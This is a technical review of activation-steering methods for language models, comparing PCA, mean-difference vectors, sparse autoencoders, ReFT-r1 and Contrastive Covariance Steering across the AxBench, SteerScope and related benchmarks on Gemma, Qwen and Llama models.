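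The judge is about as reliable as a single human rater. When five people each rated 30 steered responses, their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. This agreement is only moderate, and individual ratings can be wrong. For example, when Gemma was steered with a feature for ornithology, it described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge rated the concept as absent. Errors like this add noise to every method's score. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial in which Danish students rated some responses more generously than the judge did, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

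### The steering scores

The table gives each method's average score at each of the four layers. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small edits to the activations at several layers without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
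| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

In AxBench's steering tests, the mean difference outperforms the sparse autoencoder (SAE), but PCA, LAT and the probe all score below the SAE at every layer. Wu and colleagues also count prompting, which needs no vector, among the methods that beat SAEs. The title's claim that even simple baselines outperform SAEs is therefore true of only some baselines for steering.

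AxBench uses positive-only PCA, so its low score is no surprise. LAT, which uses both classes, scores slightly higher.

The mean difference's lead depends on the layer. It scores 2.8 times as high as PCA at layer 10 of the small model but only 1.5 times as high at layer 31 of the large one, because its score roughly halves at the later layer in each model while PCA's changes little. At layer 31, the mean difference, the SAE and LAT score within 0.024 of one another, so a comparison at only that layer would have suggested that the choice among them hardly matters.

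Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE on every concept, counting a tie as half a win. The mean difference had a win rate of 58.7%, LAT 45.8% and PCA 43.1%. These rates are much closer together than the average scores. With scores this low, two methods will often both get zero on a concept, and each tie moves the win rate towards 50%. Prompting, which rarely scores zero, had a win rate of 94.5%.

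### Detecting a concept is a different task

AxBench also tests whether a vector can detect its concept in a text. Each token's score is the projection of its activation onto the vector, and the text's score is the highest token score. AxBench measures detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

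| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA is the weakest detector in the table. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, it scores 0.559, barely better than guessing. LAT does slightly better than the standard SAE here, which is the only comparison where a method based on principal components outperforms an SAE.

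The probe detects concepts almost perfectly but steers worst of all, probably because a good detector also uses directions unrelated to the concept to cancel noise. Suppose a concept raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and both entries have noise of variance 1 with a correlation of 0.9. The best linear detector subtracts 0.9 times the second entry from the first, which removes most of the shared noise. Its weights are (1, −0.9), 42 degrees from the concept direction (1, 0). Used as a steering vector, it would also push the second entry down, although the concept doesn't change that entry. Jørgensen and Hansen make the same distinction inside an SAE, where one set of weights detects a feature and another writes it back into the activation, and they steer with the second set.

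A low detection score is stronger evidence against PCA as a steering method than a high score would be for it. If the classes hardly differ along a direction, adding that direction cannot move one class towards the other. But steering may fail even when the classes do differ along the direction, as it does for the probe.

### How ReFT-r1 learns its vector

In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues propose ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning). Like PCA and the mean difference, it steers with a single vector, but it scores more than twice as high as the mean difference because of how it finds that vector.

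During training, the vector w has two jobs. It detects the concept by giving each token t in a text the score

aₜ = max(0, wᵀhₜ)

and it steers by being added to every token, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text:

hₜ′ = hₜ + (average of the top k scores) · w

If the scores in a short text are 6, 4, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the method adds 5w to each activation. Gradient descent then adjusts w to reduce the sum of two terms. The first is the model's prediction error on the training response with w added, which falls as the desired text becomes more likely. The second is a small penalty on all scores outside the top k (the 1 in this example), which discourages w from responding to tokens largely unrelated to the concept. After training, the multiplier no longer depends on the text's scores, and Wu and colleagues set it with the same rule as for the other vectors.

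The first term gives ReFT-r1 information that PCA and the mean difference lack. Both use only the activations at one layer, while the prediction error depends on all the later layers.

Training a vector through the model doesn't always work well. The same benchmark includes an ordinary trained steering vector, with no detection score and no penalty. In later tests on the same list of concepts, the trained vector's gain over the unsteered model was 0.359 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.219 for the mean difference. On Gemma-2-9B, its gain was only 0.057, compared with 0.346 for the mean difference.

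### A second look at sparse autoencoders

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor descriptions of their features. A language model wrote these Neuronpedia descriptions based on texts on which each feature is active. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with the tags that users give their posts on 11 of Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, including those on cooking, law, physics and sports.

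Their procedure treats every SAE feature as a classifier. It measures the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active, and predicts a tag, such as "baseball", when that share exceeds a threshold. A modified F1 score measures how well the predictions match the tags, combining precision and recall and correcting for how common each tag is. The procedure then discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little estimated effect on the model's output, and keeps the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs.

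Jørgensen and Hansen steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model at layers 17 and 32, close to the layers 20 and 31 that Wu and colleagues used. They clamped the chosen feature, which means setting its activation to a fixed value α. If the feature's activation at a token was z and its direction is d, clamping changes the token's activation to

h′ = h + (α − z)d

On most tokens, a given feature is inactive, so z is zero and clamping is the same as adding αd. When the feature is already active, clamping adds less.

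In Jørgensen and Hansen's plots, the average scores for several forums are level with AxBench's LoRA scores for Gemma-2-9B, which were 0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31. These are roughly three to four times the SAE scores in AxBench, which were 0.191 and 0.140 at the same layers. Prompting still scored higher, mostly because SAE steering did worse at following the instruction and writing fluently. On the concept rating alone, the two were almost level. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model.

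Tuning might explain part of the difference from AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values of α for each feature on 20 instructions, and used repeated cross-validation to choose the value on 15 of them and score it on the other five. Wu and colleagues also chose a factor for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate choice for each feature as a departure from AxBench. The larger change is that they base each choice on more responses. If a method succeeds on 8% of its responses, a set of five contains no success about two thirds of the time, which makes the best factor indistinguishable from the others. With 15 responses, this happens less than a third of the time.

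Feature selection seems to matter more than the tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and these scored about as low as in AxBench. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, so better descriptions don't account for all of the improvement. Leaving out the test for an effect on the output made only a modest difference, as did using SAEs with more active features per token.

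Wu and colleagues had used the labelled examples to select the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts as well as the features, because their procedure searches all of a forum's tags and keeps only the 50 best matches. A tag without a good feature is therefore never tested, whereas AxBench fixes its concepts in advance and counts every failure. The tags also seem to be easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too.

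Jørgensen and Hansen say in their title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they took the baseline scores from AxBench, which tested different concepts. They did not compute a mean difference or a PCA vector for their own tags. Their results are good evidence that some SAE features steer Gemma well, but we don't know whether the mean difference would have scored just as high on "baseball". The result may also be specific to Gemma, because they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

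### SteerScope and the shuffled-label control

AxBench does not include a control vector that should have no effect, so it is hard to tell whether PCA's score of 0.105 reflects a weak effect or none. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a control, a mean difference computed after assigning the "positive" and "negative" labels at random. The paper introduces SteerScope, a suite of 15 measurements, and uses it to test 23 methods on the AxBench concepts.

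The concept list, the judge and the two Gemma-2 models were the same as in AxBench, but several other things changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 true contrast pairs for each concept, in which both responses answer the same instruction. Every single-layer method steers at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the small model and halfway through the large one. Each method uses a single steering strength for all concepts, chosen to give the highest average score. PCA again uses only the positive responses, so it doesn't benefit from the pairing.

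The next table shows how scores changed from the unsteered model on 50 text concepts with 20 English instructions each, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Gemma-2-9B. The first three columns show changes in the 0-to-2 ratings, and the last shows the change in the harmonic mean.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction | Loss in fluency | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 / 1.084 | 0.111 / 0.038 | 0.014 / 0.042 | 0.844 / 1.028 |
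| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 / 1.241 | 0.319 / 0.910 | 0.206 / 0.218 | 0.449 / 0.576 |
| Mean difference | 0.314 / 0.457 | 0.265 / 0.379 | 0.260 / 0.138 | 0.219 / 0.346 |
| PCA | 0.244 / 0.119 | 0.252 / 0.112 | 0.358 / 0.174 | 0.082 / 0.096 |
| LAT | 0.241 / 0.145 | 0.316 / 0.146 | 0.471 / 0.235 | 0.053 / 0.106 |
| SAE | 0.158 / 0.199 | 0.152 / 0.303 | 0.128 / 0.232 | 0.074 / 0.079 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 / 0.034 | 0.012 / 0.016 | 0.004 / 0.026 | −0.006 / 0.027 |

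PCA and LAT do better than the control on both models, so they have some effect in the right direction. The effect is small, less than half the mean difference's gain on either model.

PCA scored low on Gemma-2-2B even though it made the concept appear more. It raised the concept rating by 0.244, more than three quarters as much as the mean difference did, but its overall gain was only 37% as large. It also reduced fluency more. Presumably the concept often appeared in responses that were otherwise bad enough to score zero. The shuffled vector, by contrast, hardly damaged the text. Steering along a principal component therefore does affect the model's output, but much of the effect is unrelated to the concept.

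PCA, LAT and the linear probe might have scored higher on Gemma-2-9B with stronger steering. The tested strengths ranged from 0.2 to 5, and all three methods did best at 5. On the smaller model, PCA and LAT did best at 0.8, well inside the range, so the limit on strength doesn't explain their low scores there.

SteerScope's results can also be used to check AxBench's, because both include layer 20 of the same two models. The table compares AxBench's scores with SteerScope's overall gains. These measures are nearly equivalent because an unsteered response seldom contains the concept, so it usually scores zero.

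| Method | AxBench, 2B | SteerScope, 2B | AxBench, 9B | SteerScope, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.844 | 1.075 | 1.028 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.449 | 0.630 | 0.576 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.322 | 0.346 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.079 |
| LAT | 0.130 | 0.053 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| PCA | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.096 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.108 | 0.212 |

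Prompting, ReFT-r1 and the mean difference kept their order and scored close to their earlier results, even though the training texts were new and the steering strength was chosen differently. PCA scored low both times. The order of the weaker methods was less stable. SAEs lost more than half of their score and ended up level with PCA, perhaps because they do poorly with a single strength for all concepts. That would fit Jørgensen and Hansen's case for tuning each feature separately. The probe's score doubled on the large model. With 1,000 responses per method, gaps of one or two hundredths between PCA, LAT and SAEs are too small to rank them.

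Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, still using vectors from English examples. On the small model, PCA's overall gain fell from 0.082 to 0.027 and the mean difference's from 0.219 to 0.101, while prompting's gain did not fall. On the large model, the mean difference kept 88% of its gain, and PCA's rose from 0.096 to 0.143. Across methods, the concept generally carried over to other languages, but fluency and attention to the instruction suffered more than in English.

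### How many examples the methods need

Simple averages should have an advantage when examples are scarce, because they don't have to fit thousands of numbers by trial and error. To test this, Yang and colleagues recomputed the vectors from 6, 12, 36 and 72 labelled examples and measured sample efficiency, which is the overall gain as a percentage of the gain with all 144. For example, a method that gains 0.15 with 12 examples and 0.30 with 144 has a sample efficiency of 50% at 12 examples.

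On Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, as did HyperSteer, which trains one network on many concepts to produce a steering vector from a description. ReFT-r1 and LoRA needed more data to approach their full effect. Yang and colleagues leave out methods that gain less than 0.1 with all the data, because the ratio of two small numbers is unstable. PCA's gains are around or below that limit.

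A separate test with 24 examples scores every method. Yang and colleagues drew five different sets of 24 examples for each concept and averaged the overall gains.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.785 | 1.062 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.095 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.233 |
| Mean difference | 0.027 | 0.209 |
| PCA | 0.009 | 0.059 |
| LAT | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.007 |

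With only 24 examples, ReFT-r1 scores slightly higher than the mean difference on the large model, 0.233 to 0.209. With all the examples, the scores were 0.576 and 0.346. LoRA falls below the mean difference with 24 examples. Training a vector with ReFT-r1 would therefore bring little benefit over the mean difference for a model of this size with so few examples.

On the small model, however, the mean difference gained almost nothing from 24 examples, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 still had a clear effect. The mean difference therefore does not always work with so little data, even within one family of models.

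PCA and LAT scored lower than the mean difference on both models. On the small model, their scores also varied with the examples used, with a typical standard deviation across the five sets of 0.045 for PCA and 0.051 for LAT. The shuffled vector's standard deviation was 0.034, so even a meaningless vector would show most of that variation. PCA's average gain was 0.009, so a single PCA vector from 24 examples was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

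### Steering strength against side effects

AxBench penalises a method for bad prose and for ignoring the instruction, but steering can also make a model worse in ways that neither rating measures. For example, the model might make more arithmetic mistakes or comply with more harmful requests. Eleven of SteerScope's 15 measurements are for side effects. They cover instruction relevance and fluency, as AxBench does, and also general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, precise instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

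To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each deterioration by the range of its scale and average all eleven with equal weight. A fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% counts as 0.10, and so does a fall of 0.2 in the fluency rating, which runs from 0 to 2. Improvements count as negative values. They plot this average against the concept rating at every steering strength they tried.

For nearly every method with adjustable strength, steering the output further toward the concept caused more side effects. Methods that compute a vector without training, including PCA, LAT and the mean difference, generally had a worse trade-off than methods that train one. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training takes the model's output into account, whereas a direction computed from activation statistics does not limit what else changes.

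Weak steering with some methods raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering in the opposite direction eliminated the gain or reduced accuracy below the unsteered model's, so the improvement depended on the direction, not just on slightly disturbing the model.

Several activation steering methods put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but all of them also caused more side effects. The strongest, A-PSR, learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the small model and 1.30 on the large one, and it beat prompting on AxBench's own overall score. Its side effects averaged 0.11 and 0.12, which is like losing 11 or 12 percentage points on every test. A user who wants as much of the concept as possible might still accept these side effects.

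The comparison weights all eleven side effects equally, so Yang and colleagues repeated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method beat prompting in 99.8% of cases on the small model and 99.9% on the large one. When they drew weights concentrated on a few side effects, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Another method can therefore beat prompting for someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

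## Spectral methods that subtract unwanted variation

PCA finds a poor steering direction when the largest variation in the texts has nothing to do with the concept. This unwanted variation, such as in topic, length or style, also appears in texts that don't show the concept, so a method can measure it there and subtract it before looking for a direction. The directions are still the leading eigenvectors of a matrix, and nothing has to be trained.

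### Contrastive PCA

The idea comes from data analysis. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, compare a target dataset, which contains the pattern of interest, with a background dataset, which doesn't. If C₁ and C₀ are the two covariance matrices, contrastive PCA finds the direction a of length one that maximises

aᵀC₁a − r aᵀC₀a

The solution is the leading eigenvector of C₁ − rC₀, where r sets how heavily the method penalises background variation. With r = 0 the method is ordinary PCA, and with a very large r it uses only directions in which the background hardly varies.

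In one demonstration, Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten 0s and 1s on photographs of grass. The first two principal components captured variation in the grass, and the two digits overlapped. Contrastive PCA, with other photographs of grass as the background and r = 2, separated the digits into two clusters. Using photographs of bikes or the sky as the background gave similar results, so the background only has to vary in roughly the same way as the unwanted part of the target.

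The choice of r can change which direction contrastive PCA picks. Suppose the target has variances of 10 and 12 along two axes, and the background has variances of 1 and 10. Ordinary PCA picks the second axis. Subtracting r times the background variances leaves 9 and 2 when r = 1, so contrastive PCA picks the first axis. When r = 0.1, it leaves 9.9 and 11, so contrastive PCA picks the second. Abid and colleagues try 40 values of r and show the user a few that give clearly different projections, which suits exploration but doesn't provide the single vector that steering needs.

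Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022), in *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, confirmed that results are sensitive to r. In theory, r = 1 is right if the background contains exactly the noise in the target, because the subtraction then leaves only the signal. On real data, larger values often worked better, and they know of no theory explaining why. They propose maximising the ratio of target variance to background variance instead. In the example, the ratios are 10 and 1.2, which favours the first axis. Since a ratio can favour a direction in which neither dataset varies much, such as one with variances of 0.02 and 0.001, they add a constant to the background variance. This version still has a weight to set, but it separated handwritten 0s from 1s over a much wider range of settings than the subtraction did.

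Subtracting a background also helps with language model activations. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how much unwanted variation falls within the directions each method selects in a LLaMA model. At layer 16, the value was 0.97 for PCA, 0.015 for contrastive PCA and 0.005 for the paper's own method. This comparison did not test how well the directions steer the model.

Contrastive PCA has the same weakness for steering as positive-only PCA. Centring removes any shift that all the positive texts share, so a steering method has to add that shift back.

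### Spectral editing of activations

*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SEA, a method that edits activations by projecting them instead of adding a vector. SEA computes two cross-covariance matrices, one between the activations for an input and those for positive demonstrations, such as truthful answers, and the other between the input's activations and those for negative demonstrations. An SVD of each matrix ranks directions by how strongly the two sets of activations vary together. The projection keeps the leading positive directions and removes the leading negative ones. SEA edits the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, in a large share of the model's upper layers.

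A projection can only keep or remove what an activation already contains. If the first entry represents a concept, projecting (0, 5) onto that axis gives (0, 0), while adding the steering vector (2, 0) gives (2, 5). SEA is therefore probably better at suppressing a bias or a falsehood than at introducing a topic that the text hasn't mentioned.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues combine background subtraction with the mean shift. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), needs texts for several concepts. Each concept forms a class, and the other classes serve as its background.

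Let m_c be the average activation of class c, and let g be the average of all these class averages. The displacement of a class is

δ_c = m_c − g

CCS measures every activation from the common point g. The resulting scatter matrix of a class is

S_c = C_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ

where C_c is the covariance within the class. The shift stays in the matrix because the method doesn't centre each class on its own average. For a target class t, CCS subtracts the average scatter of the other classes:

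A = S_t − r · average(S_c)

The k leading eigenvectors of A become the columns of a matrix W, and the steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in their span:

v = WWᵀδ_t

Suppose that the first entry of an activation represents the concept and the second represents the topic. The target texts lean towards one topic, so their displacement is (2, 2), half of it unwanted. Within the target class, both entries have a variance of 1. The many other classes cover all sorts of topics, and their average scatter is diag(1, 7). The matrix A is then

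| | Concept | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 5 − r | 4 |
| Topic | 4 | 5 − 7r |

With k = 1, the result depends on r as follows.

| r | Leading eigenvector | Steering vector | Angle from the concept axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | along (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 45° |
| 1 | along (2, 1) | (2.4, 1.2) | 27° |
| 2.5 | along (4, 1) | (2.35, 0.59) | 14° |

A larger r removes more of the topic and leaves the concept almost intact. Keeping both eigenvectors would filter nothing out because they span the whole plane.

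The method treats the topic as unwanted only because the other classes vary in topic. If their scatter were diag(1, 1), the leading eigenvector would point along (1, 1) for every r, and the vector would remain (2, 2). A confound that occurs only in the target class therefore stays in the vector. The method can also remove part of the concept if a background class is closely related to the target.

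With only two classes, g is the midpoint between them and their displacements are equal and opposite. The matrix becomes

A = C_t − rC₀ + (1 − r)δ_tδ_tᵀ

where C₀ is the covariance of the other class. At r = 1 the last term vanishes, which leaves the matrix of contrastive PCA. The shift then enters the steering vector only when CCS projects it.

Xenos and colleagues passed some of the vectors through the model's output layer to see which tokens they favoured. For a concept about dates in programming, the mean difference in Qwen3-8B favoured "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the CCS vector favoured pieces of code for handling dates. The two were closer for surprise in Gemma-2-9B, where the mean difference favoured "wow", "trembling" and "prelude" and the CCS vector favoured "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly".

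### A test with a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by adding a confound. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups by clustering their activations, and built two training sets of equal size for each concept. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single group.

The unprojected vector in this test was δ_t, the displacement from the average of all classes. With the skewed data, its score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849. The projected vector's score fell by 12%, to 0.543, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. An oracle that used the topic labels to remove the topic direction from δ_t scored 0.583. Without topic labels, CCS closed 86% of the gap between the unprojected vector and the oracle.

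The test favours CCS because the topic groups are clusters of activations, which makes the confound close to a single direction by construction, and because the other classes presumably vary along that direction. A confound such as the writing style of one concept's author would be harder to remove. CCS also helped much less without the planted topic. Its score on the balanced data works out at about 0.62, compared with 0.565 for the unprojected vector.

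### The competing methods

The main comparison includes the mean difference, the "RepE" and "PCA" baselines described earlier, SEA, and two methods that change activations in other ways.

Linear-AcT comes from Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. They object that adding a constant can push activations outside the range the model normally produces, because positive and negative texts differ in spread as well as in average. Linear-AcT treats each coordinate separately. It sorts the values from the source texts and those from the target texts, pairs them by rank, and fits a straight line

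T(a) = ωa + β

by least squares. If a coordinate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in the source texts and 4, 6 and 8 in the target texts, the line is 2a + 2, which reproduces the target values exactly. A mean shift would add 4 to each and give 5, 6 and 7. With equal spreads, ω is 1 and the map reduces to the mean shift.

A strength between 0 and 1 sets how far Linear-AcT moves each value towards T(a). Rodríguez and colleagues fit the layers in order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place before fitting the next one. Since the maps treat each coordinate separately, they carry over an unwanted topic just as the mean difference does.

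Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane. Rotation preserves an activation's length but limits how far the activation can move. If the part of the activation in the plane has a length of 10, rotation can move the activation by at most 20, even if its total length is 100.

### The comparison on three models

Xenos and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in four domains. The AxBench tests cover 50 concepts with ten instructions each. The personality tests cover the Big Five traits, and the emotion tests cover seven emotions, with 55 neutral writing tasks such as a story about sorting laundry. The fourth domain is TruthfulQA, where the score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100. Two purpose-built classifiers judged TruthfulQA,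 and Qwen2.5-32B judged the other three domains. For personality and emotion, a steering strength counted only if fluency and relevance to the task both exceeded 85 out of 100.

The researchers tuned every method separately for each concept. They used three-fold cross-validation to choose the number of components for PCA and both k and r for CCS. The other methods have only a strength or an angle to choose. For AxBench, personality and emotion, they kept whichever strength scored highest, without testing it on separate prompts. This raises every method's score somewhat.

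The table gives the results for two of the models. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2 and the others from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen: AxBench | Qwen: personality | Qwen: emotion | Gemma: AxBench | Gemma: personality | Gemma: emotion | Gemma: TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.15 | 67.7 | 19.7 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.05 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
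| CCS | 0.86 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.58 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 | 81.6 |
| PCA, up to 32 components | 0.49 | 81.2 | 63.1 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Mean difference | 0.41 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| "RepE" | 0.33 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Angular Steering | 0.29 | 70.2 | 22.3 | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 82.1 |
| SEA | 0.23 | 68.3 | 20.9 | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 79.7 |

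CCS beat every other activation method in all 12 combinations of model and domain. PCA beat SEA and Angular Steering in every column of the table, and it beat the mean difference in five of the seven. On Llama, PCA also beat all three on personality and emotion. The "RepE" baseline scored below the mean difference in every column, as expected from a method that mixes the mean difference with within-class variation.

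SEA and Angular Steering hardly changed the text. When the researchers steered Qwen towards anger in the laundry story, both methods still produced a calm domestic scene, which scored 10 for anger compared with 5 without steering. The PCA version, in which a woman hurls everything into a roaring washing machine, scored 85. The limits of projection and rotation may partly explain these weak results, but so may the set-up, because Xenos and colleagues chose how to run the methods they compared with their own. They specify one fixed layer per model and mention only Linear-AcT as working across several, so SEA may have run in a weaker form than the original, which edits many layers.

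### Where the gain comes from

CCS differs from the mean difference in two ways. It subtracts the average of all the classes instead of a single negative class, which involves no spectral calculation, and it then projects the result. Xenos and colleagues tested each change alone on the AxBench concepts. Projection raised the mean difference's score by 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model, but raised the score of the displacement δ_t by only 0.17 to 0.19.

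By subtraction, the unprojected δ_t must have scored roughly 0.60 on Llama, 0.68 on Qwen and 0.66 on Gemma, compared with 0.46, 0.58 and 0.53 for the strongest competitors. So a plain difference between averages, measured from a better reference point, beat PCA and all the other activation baselines even without the projection.

How AxBench builds its data may explain why the reference point matters so much. Only the positive texts come from GPT-4o mini, so the ordinary mean difference contains GPT-4o mini's style along with the concept. The average over 50 concepts contains the same style, so subtracting that average removes nearly all of the style.

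TruthfulQA shows the effect of projection alone. It has only truthful and untruthful texts, so δ_t points in the same direction as the mean difference, and the choice of reference point has no effect. Gemma scored 84.8 with the mean difference and 92.2 with CCS. Some of the gains on this benchmark may come from getting a model to answer at all. When asked who collects baby teeth from under a pillow, Qwen declined to comment both without steering and with most of the methods, which counts as truthful but uninformative. With CCS, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth.

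Tuning accounts for part of CCS's lead. The chosen settings include six values of k and 15 of r, so CCS was tuned over far more settings than PCA, which has only k. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still beat all the baselines in 10 of the 12 combinations. But its AxBench score fell from 0.78 to 0.61 on Llama and from 0.84 to 0.70 on Gemma, roughly halving its lead over the strongest baseline.

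CCS also uses more data than its competitors, since every other concept's texts help to define the background. In a test on 20 concepts, however, five to ten background concepts gave most of the improvement. The average score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20. It was lower with 50, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target.

### How several components become one vector

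The PCA baseline in this comparison keeps up to 32 components, but Xenos and colleagues don't state how they combine them into one steering vector. According to the appendix, PCA uses the same code for adding a vector as CCS and the mean difference, and differs only in the vector itself. It probably projects a difference between averages onto the span of the components, as CCS does with different eigenvectors.

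If this reading is correct, the baseline is a filtered mean difference rather than PCA in the sense of AxBench. The settings chosen by cross-validation fit this reading. For personality and emotion, PCA used a single component in only one of 36 cases and 16 or 32 components in most. On TruthfulQA, it always used 32.

The AxBench concepts were more varied.

| PCA settings for the 50 AxBench concepts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
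|---|---|---|---|
| Several components | 34 | 32 | 34 |
| One component, with steering | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| One component, with strength 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

A strength of 0 means that no tested amount of steering beat the unsteered model. For concepts with this setting, which include computer vision code and date-related terms, the unsteered score counts toward PCA's average. One-component PCA with a nonzero strength was therefore preferred for only about a fifth to a quarter of the concepts.

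Filtering can improve on the full mean difference when examples are scarce, because projecting onto 32 directions removes nearly all of the sampling noise. It also removes some of the concept, so it helps only if the concept lies largely within those directions. This may be why PCA outperformed the mean difference in most columns but did worse on Gemma's personality and emotion tests.

### Why this PCA beats the one on AxBench

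On Gemma-2-9B with AxBench concepts, a baseline called "PCA" scored 0.128 at layer 20 in Wu and colleagues' original benchmark and 0.53 at layer 21 in Xenos and colleagues' tests.

The layers are too close together to explain the gap. A different judge and different strength settings probably matter, but they should affect other methods too, and the mean difference's gain hardly changed. It was 0.346 on this model in SteerScope, which also reports gains over the unsteered model, and 0.31 in the newer comparison. PCA's gain almost quadrupled between the two, from 0.096 to 0.36.

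Most of the increase must therefore come from changes that affect PCA in particular. AxBench uses one row per token and a single component, whereas here each text is averaged into one row and most concepts use several components.

PCA also seems to gain more than other methods from tuning the strength separately for each concept. In the emotion tests, it did worse than the mean difference when all seven emotions shared a strength, but on two of the three models it did better when each emotion had its own. Xenos and colleagues attribute this to PCA's best strength varying more between emotions. AxBench also tunes the strength for each concept, but scores it on separate instructions. Choosing the best strength on the tested instructions benefits a method with erratic results more than a steady one.

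### Human ratings, text quality and prompting

Xenos and colleagues checked the automatic judge against 23 people, who rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them. The responses covered ten AxBench concepts and five conditions: CCS, Linear-AcT, PCA, the mean difference and no steering. The people and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order. Both gave CCS a score of 1.01, while Linear-AcT, the next best, scored 0.50 with one and 0.66 with the other. When responses to the same instruction were compared, CCS won 58 to 67% of the time.

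Human and automatic ratings agreed less on individual responses. Their correlation was 0.55 for both the concept and relevance to the instruction, but only 0.19 for fluency, where people gave 77% of the responses the top rating and the judge was stricter. Most responses had a single rater. The study also left out code, mathematics and punctuation, so it covers the concepts that are easiest for people to recognise.

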